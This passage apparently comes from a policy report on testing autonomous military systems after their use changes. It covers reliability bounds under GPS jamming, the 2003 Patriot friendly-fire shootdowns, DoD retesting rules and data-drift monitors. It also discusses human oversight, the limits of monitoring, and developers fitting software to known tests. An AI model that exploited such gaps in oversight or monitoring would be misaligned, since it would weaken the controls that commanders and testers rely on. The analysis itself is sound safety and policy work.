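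Testers are also the wrong people to accept the remaining risk. They can report that an aircraft probably fails in fewer than one mission in a hundred, but whether that is good enough depends on the value of the mission, the danger to people on the ground and the alternatives. Glosson could weigh these factors in 1991. A tester who had to accept the risk would have a strong reason to refuse anything unproven, because they would be blamed for a crash and get little credit for a successful mission. The guidebook does not settle who should propose a use or be accountable for it, and US rules on retesting fill only part of this gap.

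Some changes would happen without anyone proposing them. The Department of Defense discusses systems that continue to learn after they enter service, which are not yet widespread. Its example is a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and then learns to avoid brown surfaces. The change might be barely perceptible, but the vehicle might now avoid a usable dirt road. A test shows only how such a vehicle behaved at the time, so whoever has the duty to notice changes must monitor it continually.

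The Department warns of two opposite dangers. The first is that a commander may use an autonomous system in a new way for which it is unfit, and the enemy may be able to exploit its weaknesses. The second is that testers may apply burdensome or outdated procedures, so that a useful adaptation arrives late and costs too much, or commanders never try it. The second danger is easy to underrate because people don't usually investigate a mission that never took place, as they would a crash. Units that change their drones' tactics and software in combat, as Ukraine's do, cannot wait for a test programme designed for a fighter aircraft.

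### A surveillance aircraft under jamming

The Department's other example shows how large both dangers can be. An autonomous aircraft that navigates by GPS was designed for surveillance in a low-intensity conflict. Commanders now want to use it in a war where the enemy jams GPS. The numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose the aircraft has flown 300 test missions, 285 with GPS and 15 under jamming, and has never failed. A failure here means that it left its assigned area or did not come back. If it fails with probability *p* on each mission, and the missions are independent, the chance of no failures in 300 is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

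(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

The bound is therefore about 1%. The true rate may be much lower, but if it were any higher, a clean record of 300 missions would have been less than 5% likely.

This 1% is an average over a particular mix of missions, 95% with GPS and 5% jammed. To see what happens when the mix changes, let *g* be the failure rate with GPS and *j* the failure rate under jamming. The test results are reasonably compatible with any pair of rates for which

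(1 − *g*)²⁸⁵ × (1 − *j*)¹⁵ ≥ 0.05.

For the old mix, the worst such pair has both rates at about 1%, which gives the same bound as before. Now suppose that 80% of missions are jammed. The overall failure rate becomes 0.2*g* + 0.8*j*. The worst pair for this mix has *g* = 0 and puts all the possible failures into the jammed missions, because the 285 clean missions leave little room for failures with GPS and those missions now count for less. Then

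*j* = 1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 0.181, and 0.8 × 0.181 ≈ 0.145.

The upper bound has risen from about 1% to about 14.5%, although the aircraft is the same and has had no new failure. It may cope well with jamming, but 15 jammed missions without a failure are weak evidence of that. An aircraft that failed in one jammed mission out of ten would still get through 15 such missions without a failure about 21% of the time (0.9¹⁵).

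To bring the overall bound back to 1%, testers need 0.8*j* to be no more than 0.01, so *j* can be at most 0.0125. The number *n* of jammed missions without a failure must satisfy

(1 − 0.0125)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9875 ≈ 238.2.

That means 239 missions in all, 224 more than the 15 already flown. At two a day, the extra missions would take 16 weeks. Allowing for one failure among the jammed missions would raise the total to about 378.

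| Share of missions jammed | Upper bound from the original 300 missions | Clean jammed missions needed for a 1% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0% | 15 (already flown) |
| 80% | 14.5% | 239 |
| 100% | 18.1% | 299 |

The calculation assumes that the failure rate stays the same within each condition, that nobody changes the aircraft or its software, that testers recognise every failure, and that all jamming is alike. If all 15 jammed missions took place on one range against one jammer, they are closer to one experiment repeated 15 times than to a sample of the jamming an enemy might use. It is also doubtful that failures are independent, because autonomous aircraft with identical software may all make the same mistake on the same day, whereas different crews make different mistakes. The 80% is a forecast, and it could prove wrong if the enemy buys more jammers.

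This is possible only if testers recorded the conditions of each mission. Nobody could tell from the summary "300 missions, no failures" that only 15 of them were jammed. The Department notes that new missions are harder to assess when details of the test conditions are incomplete.

### What earlier evidence can add

When the operational profile (the mix of conditions in use) changes, reliability engineers can reweight the results for each condition, as above. Reweighting takes almost no effort, but it adds no evidence about a condition that testers have rarely tried.

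Engineers face the same problem when they argue that a component is *proven in use*, meaning that its service record can replace some new testing. IEC 61508, the international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, allows such arguments only if the earlier conditions of use were the same as the new ones or sufficiently close. Where they differ, engineers must analyse what effects the differences could have. By this standard, the surveillance aircraft's 285 missions with GPS support a claim about further missions with GPS, but no number of them would support a claim about navigating under jamming. The Patriot air-defence system had also been tested, but in 2003 it met conditions that those tests had not represented.

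The flights made before the jammers arrived are still good evidence about the wings and landing gear, which jamming does not affect. But the engineers have to show which parts it does affect, and they might think only of navigation and forget that the aircraft's radios take their time signal from GPS.

Engineers can also use physics to answer some questions without hundreds of flights. Suppose an aircraft without GPS estimates its position from its own motion, and the error grows by about 1 kilometre an hour. On a three-hour mission along a border, the error will reach about 3 kilometres, which is too much if the safety margin is 2 kilometres. If the error grows by only 100 metres an hour, engineers have a reason to expect success and can concentrate their flights on whatever might make the error grow faster, such as violent turns or a long wait before take-off.

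Testers can also use evidence from similar systems, if they are careful about how much weight they give it. Suppose another aircraft with the same navigation unit has flown 100 jammed missions without a failure. If those missions count in full, the surveillance aircraft has in effect flown 115 jammed missions without a failure, and the bound under the new mix falls from 14.5% to about 2.1%. If each counts as half a mission, because the other aircraft flies more slowly, the bound is about 3.6%. Because the weight affects the bound so much, testers should justify it by comparing the two aircraft, before they know which weight would allow the mission to go ahead.

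The GBU-12 test on the pickup truck relied heavily on knowledge of this kind. Ball described the bomb as a proven weapon, used for many years on several aircraft, so the team concentrated on the F-35's new software. That seems reasonable, since a bomb falls much the same way from any aircraft. One hit and no misses provides almost no information on its own, because the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still 95%. Nearly all the confidence behind the certification had to come from what engineers already knew about the bomb and from their other work on the software. The bomb's long service did not show whether the new software would release it at the right moment.

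A commander may be able to use the surveillance aircraft without ignoring the 14.5% or waiting 16 weeks. Engineers could add a simple monitor that sends the aircraft home when its estimated position becomes too uncertain, provided the monitor does not depend on GPS. The commander could then approve jammed missions over open sea, where a lost aircraft would probably hurt nobody, and keep the aircraft away from towns and borders. Those flights could count towards the 224 if the jamming resembles what the aircraft will meet elsewhere and somebody checks each recording for failures. Whoever checks the recordings would also count any mission the monitor cut short as a failure to do the job, even if the aircraft came home safely.

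## Patriot in 2003: a tested system in conditions its tests did not represent

Patriot is a US Army system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Each battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station where a crew watches the radar tracks. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which puts it in the Department of Defense's category of operator-supervised autonomous weapons.

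During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries with operators on duty shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. A US battery destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado over Kuwait on 23 March local time, killing the pilot and navigator. On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

### How the battery took a Tornado for a missile

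The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives the findings of the British board of inquiry. The Tornado was returning to base from a mission over Iraq when the Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them. Such missiles home on radar transmissions, and Patriot's computer identified them partly by their flight profile. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The board thought the criteria should have been based on the actual threat from Iraq.

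*Identification friend or foe* (IFF) should have prevented the mistake. A battery sends a radio challenge, and equipment in a friendly aircraft automatically replies. The battery's encrypted challenge, Mode 4, was working, but the Tornado did not reply, most likely because its IFF had lost power. Ground crew had checked the equipment before the engines started, and the cockpit did not warn of every power failure, so the airmen did not know about the fault and had no reason to follow the procedure for returning without IFF. The battery could not try the unencrypted Mode 1 because nobody had loaded the codes. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although a complete power failure would presumably have disabled both modes.

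The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. As a result, the crew saw little of the wider air picture. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery, though crewed, was working apart from its headquarters. The board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly if they had had a better picture.

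The crew had about one minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with more focus on generic threats than on false alarms. They followed their rules of engagement. If they had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

US Central Command put more weight on the failed IFF, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The longer British list of causes is more useful to a tester because IFF equipment will sometimes fail, and the other safeguards have to work when it does.

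### The second accident

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could select a target but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and led the Army's efforts to improve operators' vigilance after the accidents.

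On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor used its own seeker to search for a ballistic missile, found none, and hit the F/A-18.

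Central Command's published summary gave a different account. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and the command centre all mistook the aircraft itself for a missile, and each one's report made the others more confident. The summary did not explain why. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, an NBC story reposted by NBC News Clone, adds that the centre ordered a battery to "launch status" and that soldiers broke the procedures for doing this, which fits Hawley's account fairly well. On either account, the batteries' agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because two batteries with the same kind of radar and software can make the same mistake.

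### Nine missiles and 41,000 sorties

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside advisers to the Secretary of Defense, concluded that Patriot's operating methods, displays and software were a poor match for this war. They suited a heavy missile attack, in which a crew has to rely on automation. In 30 days, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, and the board judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. Over the same period, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile engaged.

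The coalition had about 60 Patriot fire units in the region. Suppose that each unit had one opportunity to misjudge each sortie, and that the chance of a fatal mistake was one in a million. The expected number of accidents would be

41,000 × 60 × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 2.5.

There were two, though the close match is partly luck, because no unit saw every sortie and some units must have seen the same aircraft many times. But the board also put the number of possible observations in the millions and warned that, with that many, even very unlikely failures could lead to accidents.

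The same error rate would have done little harm in the kind of war that suited the automatic mode. With 500 incoming missiles and 1,000 friendly sorties (invented figures), the expected number of accidents would be 0.06, alongside 500 engagements of real missiles. In Iraq, 2 of the 11 engagements (18%) were mistakes. As with the surveillance aircraft under jamming, the operational profile had changed, so the old record was a poor guide to the new risk.

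An ordinary test is unlikely to reveal a fault this rare. If testers flew 1,000 friendly aircraft past one battery, they would have a 99.9% chance of seeing no accident. They would learn more by counting wrong classifications, which seem to have been much more common than shootdowns. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, includes an account by a CBS reporter who was with a Patriot battery. According to the reporter, the system showed operators ballistic missiles that did not exist and labelled friendly aircraft as missiles, and it corrected only some of these errors itself.

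The Army had tested the newest version of Patriot, and DOT&E had issued its report in October 2002, five months before the war. According to DOT&E's *Phased Array Tracking Radar Interception on Target (PATRIOT)/Medium Extended Air Defense System* (2004), the system had proved effective against a limited set of threats. The testers had only one flight simulator, so they could examine only one battery at a time, and the tests could not show how two batteries and a headquarters might reinforce one another's errors.

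But some of the failures were already familiar. Mode 4 had performed poorly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), aircraft in earlier exercises had received so many challenges that their IFF equipment became overloaded. Philip Coyle, a former head of DOT&E, recalled that tests in the early 1990s had found communications problems in telling friend from foe. Despite this evidence, nobody fixed the problem, and it is unclear whether anyone formally accepted the risk of going to war without a fix.

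Hawley traces the logic of Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an anti-missile system of the early 1970s whose designers expected it to fight the opening of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among many more objects that are hard to identify. The Army fielded Patriot in 1984 with guidance not to use automatic mode, but crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 because the engagements were too fast and complicated for direct human control. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but none were shot down, and the Army came to rely on the mode while giving its crews less training. Hawley had warned about this in a 1992 working paper.

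### What the operators' presence was worth

The operators in the accidents were arguably supervising in name only. People tend to accept an automated system's answer without looking for evidence against it (*automation bias*), and the Army had trained Patriot crews to do that. Hawley writes that officials considered the requirement for "positive human control" satisfied even if it meant little more than "a warm body" at the console. He argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated. The job is also hard to do well. A general who asked for Hawley's help described it as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic.

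If this is right, stating in a test report that an operator was present adds very little. The share of Patriot's faults that operators caught is unknown, though they may have caught some. False tracks were apparently common, but only two ended in a shootdown. The crews, the software's own corrections or the launchers' standby setting could have stopped the others.

The Defense Science Board was more hopeful about operators and recommended giving them more oversight and control, with new software, displays and training to make this possible. The Army briefing likewise advised crews to operate the system manually. The Tornado case supports both recommendations, because the aircraft would probably have survived if the crew had hesitated.

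But putting the launchers on standby was also meant to give people more control, and it contributed to the second accident, eleven days after the first. Hawley doubts that anyone can reliably supervise a complex automated system for long periods. Hawley also thinks more control could do harm in a large missile attack, because a crew that checked every track would be overwhelmed. Hawley accepts automation but wants crews to learn from hard cases when to trust it.

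These two views are compatible if extra control comes with the means to use it. Operators can correct a machine if they have information it lacks and know what it will do next. Extra control alone would not have helped the crew that fired at the Tornado much, because they had only a limited link to the wider air picture. Nor would it have done much for the tactical director on 2 April, who either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure.

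People also misidentify aircraft when no Patriot computer has given them wrong information. Two days after the Tornado's loss, a US F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery, believing its radar had targeted the aircraft. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody. Government Executive reported that the battery's crew had left the system on automatic while they took cover, and that it had wrongly identified the F-16 as hostile. If so, this was the only one of the three incidents with no operator at the console.

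Similar incidents have happened more recently. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected safely (Fabey, *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*). Navy investigators blamed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment (Seck, *Five minutes of chaos*, 2025). In March 2026 three US F-15Es came down over Kuwait, and all six crew survived. CENTCOM attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences (*Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe*, 2026). The investigation was still under way, but people familiar with the matter suspected that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18, and therefore a human pilot, was responsible (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*).

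These cases mean that testers asked to approve a system without operators should compare it with the crews that forces actually have, who may be tired, new to the job or short of working equipment. The cases do not show that machines make fewer such mistakes, because nobody can calculate an error rate from the accidents alone.

### What changed, and what later tests found

After the second accident, the quickest remedy was to restrict Patriot's firing. The Air Force, which controls Patriot units in operations, barred them from engaging anything without its specific permission, even in self-defence. There is often too little time to get permission before a ballistic missile arrives, so in Hawley's view the order took Patriot out of combat, though luckily no more missiles came.

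More lasting changes followed. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radio for battalion command posts, better software for classifying and matching tracks, and revised tactics. Instructors began using incidents like those of 2003 and teaching trainees how to question the system's classifications. But Hawley found that courses had not become much longer, and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they were fully proficient. The Defense Science Board had expected a successor system, with radars covering all directions, to give crews a better picture of the airspace, but the Department of Defense later decided not to field it.

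Later tests confirmed only some of the improvements. Patriot worked markedly better with other air-defence systems than it had in 2002, according to DOT&E's *Patriot / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program* (2007), but the new software gave some operators more work and sometimes required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. In 2010 DOT&E concluded that the system had become too complex for its operators' abilities and training. By 2017 it had tested four successive software versions and found in each case that training was inadequate for complex engagements.

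The last of these versions was supposed to improve identification and reduce false tracks. A year later DOT&E rated it comparable to or better than its predecessor overall, but found new problems in how the operators and the system worked together. The detailed results are classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether the faults behind the 2003 accidents are gone. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

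Patriot testing was slow to reflect the conditions of 2003. In 2012 DOT&E was still asking the Army to upgrade its simulators so that they could model IFF. It also wanted targets launched without warning over longer periods, to better test how a bored crew would perform. In one test that year, the crews accidentally overheard the range's radio network during the launches.

In 2004, DOT&E first recommended testing Patriot in joint exercises with large numbers of different aircraft. It also recommended a flight test against an anti-radiation missile target, the kind of weapon the crew had mistaken the Tornado for. Both recommendations were still open in 2017.

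## US rules on when a changed system or use must be tested again

Between the Army's tests of Patriot and the 2003 war, the traffic around the batteries changed far more than the batteries did. The Department of Defense now has two sets of rules on when such a change should lead to new tests. Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The Department first issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and rewrote it in January 2023. Manual 5000.101, issued in December 2024, also covers unarmed systems.

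### Approval before a weapon reaches the forces

The Department of Defense requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering in the first review and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment in the second.

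The first review mostly covers plans. The officials check, for example, that the weapon will keep its attacks within the time and area its commander intends, and that there is a plan for realistic tests. By the second review, they should have results to examine. They must also verify that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct bad behaviour that shows up later, and that monitoring will detect changes in "operational environment, data inputs, and use".

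Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from both reviews. So are operator-supervised weapons that defend a base, a crewed ship or a deployed drone against sudden or massed attacks, provided they fire at objects and not at people. Patriot in automatic mode would probably qualify when it guards a base. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need, but the testing rules still apply. The directive does not cover munitions that an operator guides by laser, such as the GBU-12.

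Outsiders know little about how often the reviews take place. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, cited a 2019 Congressional Research Service report saying that no weapon was known to have gone through one, and found no evidence that this had changed since. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense about the 2023 rewrite thought it made the process clearer without adding major new limits.

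The Department requires a new review for modified versions of an approved weapon if their algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. This is close to a rule on adapted use, but its scope is uncertain. If a drone has the same software but a new mission, one could argue that it is not a modified version, or that the new mission is itself the modification. The reviews also take place before development and before fielding, and a unit that tries something new with a drone it already owns is neither developing nor fielding a weapon.

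### Operating states and the transition matrix

All weapons under the directive must go through realistic testing, whether or not senior officials review them. This includes analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behaviour that nobody programmed and that arises when parts of a system interact. For example, engineers might program two drones to approach a target by the shortest route and stay 200 metres from each other. Each drone would work well when tested alone, but when flown together they might keep each other away from the target until their batteries ran out.

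After the initial operational test, changes to the system require further testing to make sure that critical safety features still work. Testers also have to look for new *operating states*. The Department defines an operating state as a variable or set of variables that reflects the system's status. The *state transition matrix* describes which states the system can move between.

A hypothetical drone that hunts enemy radar vehicles could have four states: flying to its area (transit), looking for radars (search), attacking one (attack) and going home (return). In the matrix below, 1 means the drone can move directly from the state on the left to the state at the top, and 0 means it cannot.

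| From | Transit | Search | Attack | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transit | – | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Search | 0 | – | 1 | 1 |
| Attack | 0 | 1 | – | 1 |
| Return | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

The drone can break off an attack and resume its search. But once it turns for home, it never leaves the return state, so a commander who recalls it knows it will not attack anything on the way.

Suppose engineers fit a better infrared camera. This changes the search state but not the matrix. The directive requires additional tests tailored to a new or revised state, so testers might fly searches at night and over warm ground, and count missed radars and false detections. They might sensibly add a few complete missions, because a change in what the drone detects may also change which targets it chooses.

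A second change looks smaller. The engineers let a returning drone resume its search if it notices something promising, which turns one entry in the matrix, from return to search, from 0 to 1. Every state still works exactly as it did, and a test of any one of them would find nothing wrong. But the number of two-step routes from return to attack is the entry for return to search multiplied by the entry for search to attack. It used to be

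0 × 1 = 0, and it is now 1 × 1 = 1.

A drone that its commander has recalled can therefore attack.

The new entry also raises the number of possible ten-move sequences starting in transit from 2 to 144. The original drone could only alternate between searching and attacking, then choose at the last move whether to go home. This is why the Department warns that a change to the matrix may require a new operational test of the whole system. DOT&E decides whether a new test is needed.

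Adding a fifth state, such as circling out of range while waiting for orders, would require tests of that state and add a row and a column to the matrix.

These rules conflict somewhat with the demand for rapid reprogramming. If an enemy changes its radars, engineers may have to update the drone every week, and each update requires some testing. The Department's response is to use automated tools and simulation wherever feasible. These should work fairly well for checking old safety features, but less well for finding out how the system behaves in the field in a new state.

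### Monitoring after fielding

The military department or agency that owns a weapon must also provide for monitoring to find out when changes in the weapon's design or operational environment call for more testing. Including the environment is important because a rule limited to design changes would not have covered the surveillance aircraft that met more jamming, or Patriot in Iraq. If the current rule had applied in 2003, the Army would have had to ask whether its old tests were still good evidence, though it might have answered wrongly or too late.

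The owner must coordinate this monitoring with DOT&E and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The monitoring is meant to give enough confidence that the weapon will continue to avoid unintended engagements and resist interference, but the Department sets no numerical threshold.

The requirement to monitor changes in use appears only among the items officials verify at the second senior review. If a weapon is exempt from review, nobody has an explicit duty to watch for changes in its use, only for changes in its design or surroundings. This gap may be a drafting accident, and a careful owner would monitor all three. But it would be worth fixing, because exempt weapons include some of those that forces use most.

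Some evidence suggests that monitoring gets too little attention in practice. GAO surveyed ten officials, each working on a different Pentagon project that uses AI for tasks such as identifying targets and processing surveillance. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three did not know whether their projects would be continuously monitored after deployment. Six had identified risks in operational use. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample. Some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons under the directive, but officials should still know whether the systems they are building will be monitored.

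### Hidden data and drift

In Manual 5000.101, its more detailed guidance for operational testers, the Department of Defense makes the programme manager, who runs the purchase of a system, responsible for a plan that includes the criteria for testing it again after fielding. The Department does not list the criteria itself, which is reasonable because a supply boat and a missile need different ones. But a programme manager who is short of money has a reason to choose criteria that will rarely require a new test. DOT&E must review and approve the test plans for programmes on its oversight list, which provides some protection.

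Testers must keep some of their data hidden from the developers. Developers train a model (the part of the software that learns from data) on one set of examples, adjust it with a second and measure it on a third, which they share with the testers. The testers hold a fourth set, which includes unfamiliar conditions and faulty inputs, that the developers never see.

Developers can fit software to a known test without meaning to cheat. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of an image classifier on the same 200 images, and each version has a true accuracy of 90%. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 94% by luck. On images withheld from the developer, it will probably score about 90%.

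Hidden data is less useful for detecting problems with adapted uses. The Department tells testers to base the hidden set on existing scenarios, such as those used for defence planning. It also expects the set to grow, but a new tactic that a unit invents will not be in it until somebody reports the tactic and collects examples.

Testers must also make it possible to detect *data drift* promptly. Drift occurs when the inputs a system meets in use no longer resemble those it met in training and testing. A drift monitor could in principle detect a new tactic that no one had reported. Suppose 20% of a drone's test missions took place at dusk, and a unit now flies 30% of its missions then. A simple monitor might raise an alarm whenever at least 8 of the last 20 missions took place at dusk. If the share were still 20%, a given set of 20 missions would trigger the alarm about 3% of the time. At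 the new share of 30%, a set would trigger it only about 23% of the time. A monitor that used the last 200 missions, with the same false-alarm rate, would detect the change more than 90% of the time, but only after the unit had flown 200 missions at the new share.

The monitor also needs data. No recordings can be recovered from a munition that destroys itself, and jamming may stop it from sending data before then. Even with data, the monitor can't detect a change in something it doesn't measure.

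### Two gaps in the manual

The manual excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI, and its methods would be hard to extend to them. Testing on hidden data works because a tester can compare the software's answer with a correct one, such as "radar vehicle" or "lorry". Software that has learned by trial and reward produces a long series of actions, and there may be no single correct action at any step. Testers would need hidden scenarios and simulators instead of hidden pictures, as well as a way to score a whole mission. A weapon that uses such software still has to meet the directive's requirements, so its testers must test it without a detailed procedure.

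The second gap concerns the absent operator. The Department lists eight things for testers to evaluate under human-machine integration, and six are mainly about the user. They include whether the user can predict what the system will do, recognise unexpected behaviour, and react in time to prevent harm. These evaluations are useful when a supervisor has a steady link, but once the link fails, testers have no user reactions to measure.

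Some of these measures still make sense without a supervisor. The officer who launches a drone needs to predict its behaviour, perhaps more than a supervisor does, because he or she cannot correct it later. The manual's nearest substitute for a supervisor who recognises and reacts to problems is a requirement that testers support automatic alerts, automatic disengagement and a return to safer modes or older software. The Department does not list measures for these functions, but testers could assess them as they would a human supervisor, by introducing faults and recording what share the monitor catches, how quickly it acts and how often it interrupts a mission needlessly.

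### Revisions in 2026

Pressure to change the directive grew during 2026. At a Senate hearing on 19 May, which Military Times covered, Senator Joni Ernst said the Pentagon was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions faster than the directive's writers had foreseen. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, agreed that the policy "absolutely needs updating". He expected it to change more often and to distinguish between levels of risk. Senator Elissa Slotkin said Congress, not private companies, should set the limits.

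On 5 June the President ordered the Department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). It is unclear whether the Department met the 3 September deadline. The directive's central phrase still seems to be in use, at least in speech. In November, Michael was still insisting on "appropriate human judgment at every level", according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says*.

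The President's memorandum also requires military AI to be robust, which the White House defines as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Taken literally, this would require testers to gather evidence about adapted uses before anyone has thought of them. They could test a sample of plausible uses, but they could not list every condition the designer did not intend.

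The new version of the directive may also have to deal with software that commands many weapons at once. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that officials still apply the directive mainly to the drone or munition, although command software may soon select the targets and decide which drone attacks them. An update to that software can change how every drone in a force fights without changing the code on any drone, so officials who examine only the drones will miss a change that could call for retesting. The existing definition may already be broad enough to cover command software, since it depends on what a weapon system can do, not on what it is made of.

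The military has not publicly released its revised targeting doctrine of April 2026. According to NDTV, the doctrine says the speed of future warfare might require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and holds commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks. If commanders move from starting each action themselves to monitoring actions that AI starts, the concept of operations will have changed, and tests in which a person started each action will be weak evidence for the new arrangement.

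In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own rules as part of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the rules would require systems to allow human supervision, include ways to intervene or stop an attack, and have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. Systems would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The rules would write the existing review process into law, making it harder for a later Secretary of Defense to abolish.

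Some of these requirements are hard to apply to a weapon with no data link. Manual control is of little use if no command can reach the weapon, and a record of its reasoning may be destroyed with it. Much would depend on whether officials accepted supervision before launch as enough.

The committee also proposed a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could be very useful for autonomous systems, since no crew will be there to describe the near misses. Before 2003, such a repository might have brought together Patriot's false tracks and its repeated problems with identifying friendly aircraft. But officials would also need to record how many missions went well. Without that record, twelve incidents at dusk and three by day could make dusk seem more dangerous even if the force flew ten times as many missions at dusk.

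The committee would make DOT&E responsible for ensuring that the systems work in realistic conditions, while the Pentagon was proposing to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. These provisions were not yet law in the autumn. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm briefing of 17 November, treats the defence bill as unfinished and reports that Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections. Senator Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill on which the committee based its text, is in line to chair the committee from January 2027, so the provisions may well return even if they are dropped this year.

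### When only the tactics change

Suppose the radar-hunting drone has passed its senior reviews and its tests, in which it flew alone over open desert. The enemy then starts hiding its radars among lorries, so a unit begins launching six drones at a time along a busy road, with the software unchanged.

The rules on changes to the system do not apply, since the states and the matrix are the same. A tester could define the operating state broadly enough to include the number of other drones nearby, but would have to think to do so. The road is arguably a new operational environment, so the owner's monitoring might detect it. Flying in groups of six is harder to describe as a change of environment. Because this drone went through senior review, its monitoring should also cover changes in use, though somebody would have to tell the people doing the monitoring about any such change.

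Under the most relevant rule, the Department of Defense requires combatant commanders, who run operations in a region or of a particular kind, to use these weapons in ways consistent with their design, testing, training and established tactics. Launching six drones down a busy road probably breaks that rule. The commander should therefore stop and ask for evidence, but the Department does not set out a quick way to get it or name an official who can approve the tactic in the meantime.

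In one case, a change of use clearly requires approval even if the weapon itself has not changed. If a weapon is exempt because it defends a base against missiles, a commander who wants to use it to hunt lorries must first get specific approval, because the exemption does not cover that use.

| Document | Who must notice | Who must produce evidence | Who accepts the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | The weapon's owner, with two Pentagon offices | The owner, partly as DOT&E directs | Senior officials, if a review applies; nobody named for a new tactic alone |
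| Manual 5000.101 | The programme manager sets the triggers; testers support monitoring | Operational test agencies | Nobody named |
| Targeting doctrine of 2026, as NDTV reports it | No duty reported | No duty reported | Commanders answer for priorities, effects and timing |
| Senate committee's text, as the Arms Control Association reports it | Human supervisors, with help from the incident repository | DOT&E would ensure that systems work as expected | Senior officials at review; commanders and operators for each use of force |

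So a change of tactics alone might not trigger new testing unless a commander recognises that it goes beyond what was tested. There is a reasonable case for this, since most changes of tactics are harmless and testing each one would take too long. The commander also knows more about the situation than officials in Washington. But a commander can't stay within the limits of the tests without knowing what they showed, and a long classified test report is little help to a unit planning an attack for that evening.

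Since September 2026, the Department's latest software rules have required a person to review and approve any change that AI makes to safety-critical code, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. This requirement does not apply to the unit with six drones, because the unit has not changed any code.

The manual offers two partial remedies that need no new law. Test plans must include *model cards*, which are short documents on what an AI model is for, how it performed under various conditions and where it falls short. A version written for commanders could state that testers have flown the drone only alone and only over desert. Programme managers also choose the criteria for retesting, so they can include tactics. For this drone, they might list launching more than one at a time and attacking within a kilometre of a road that civilians use. The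 list would have to be short, or units would stop reading it, and it would still depend on the programme manager guessing which tactics matter.

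## Crewless ships: proving that nobody aboard is needed

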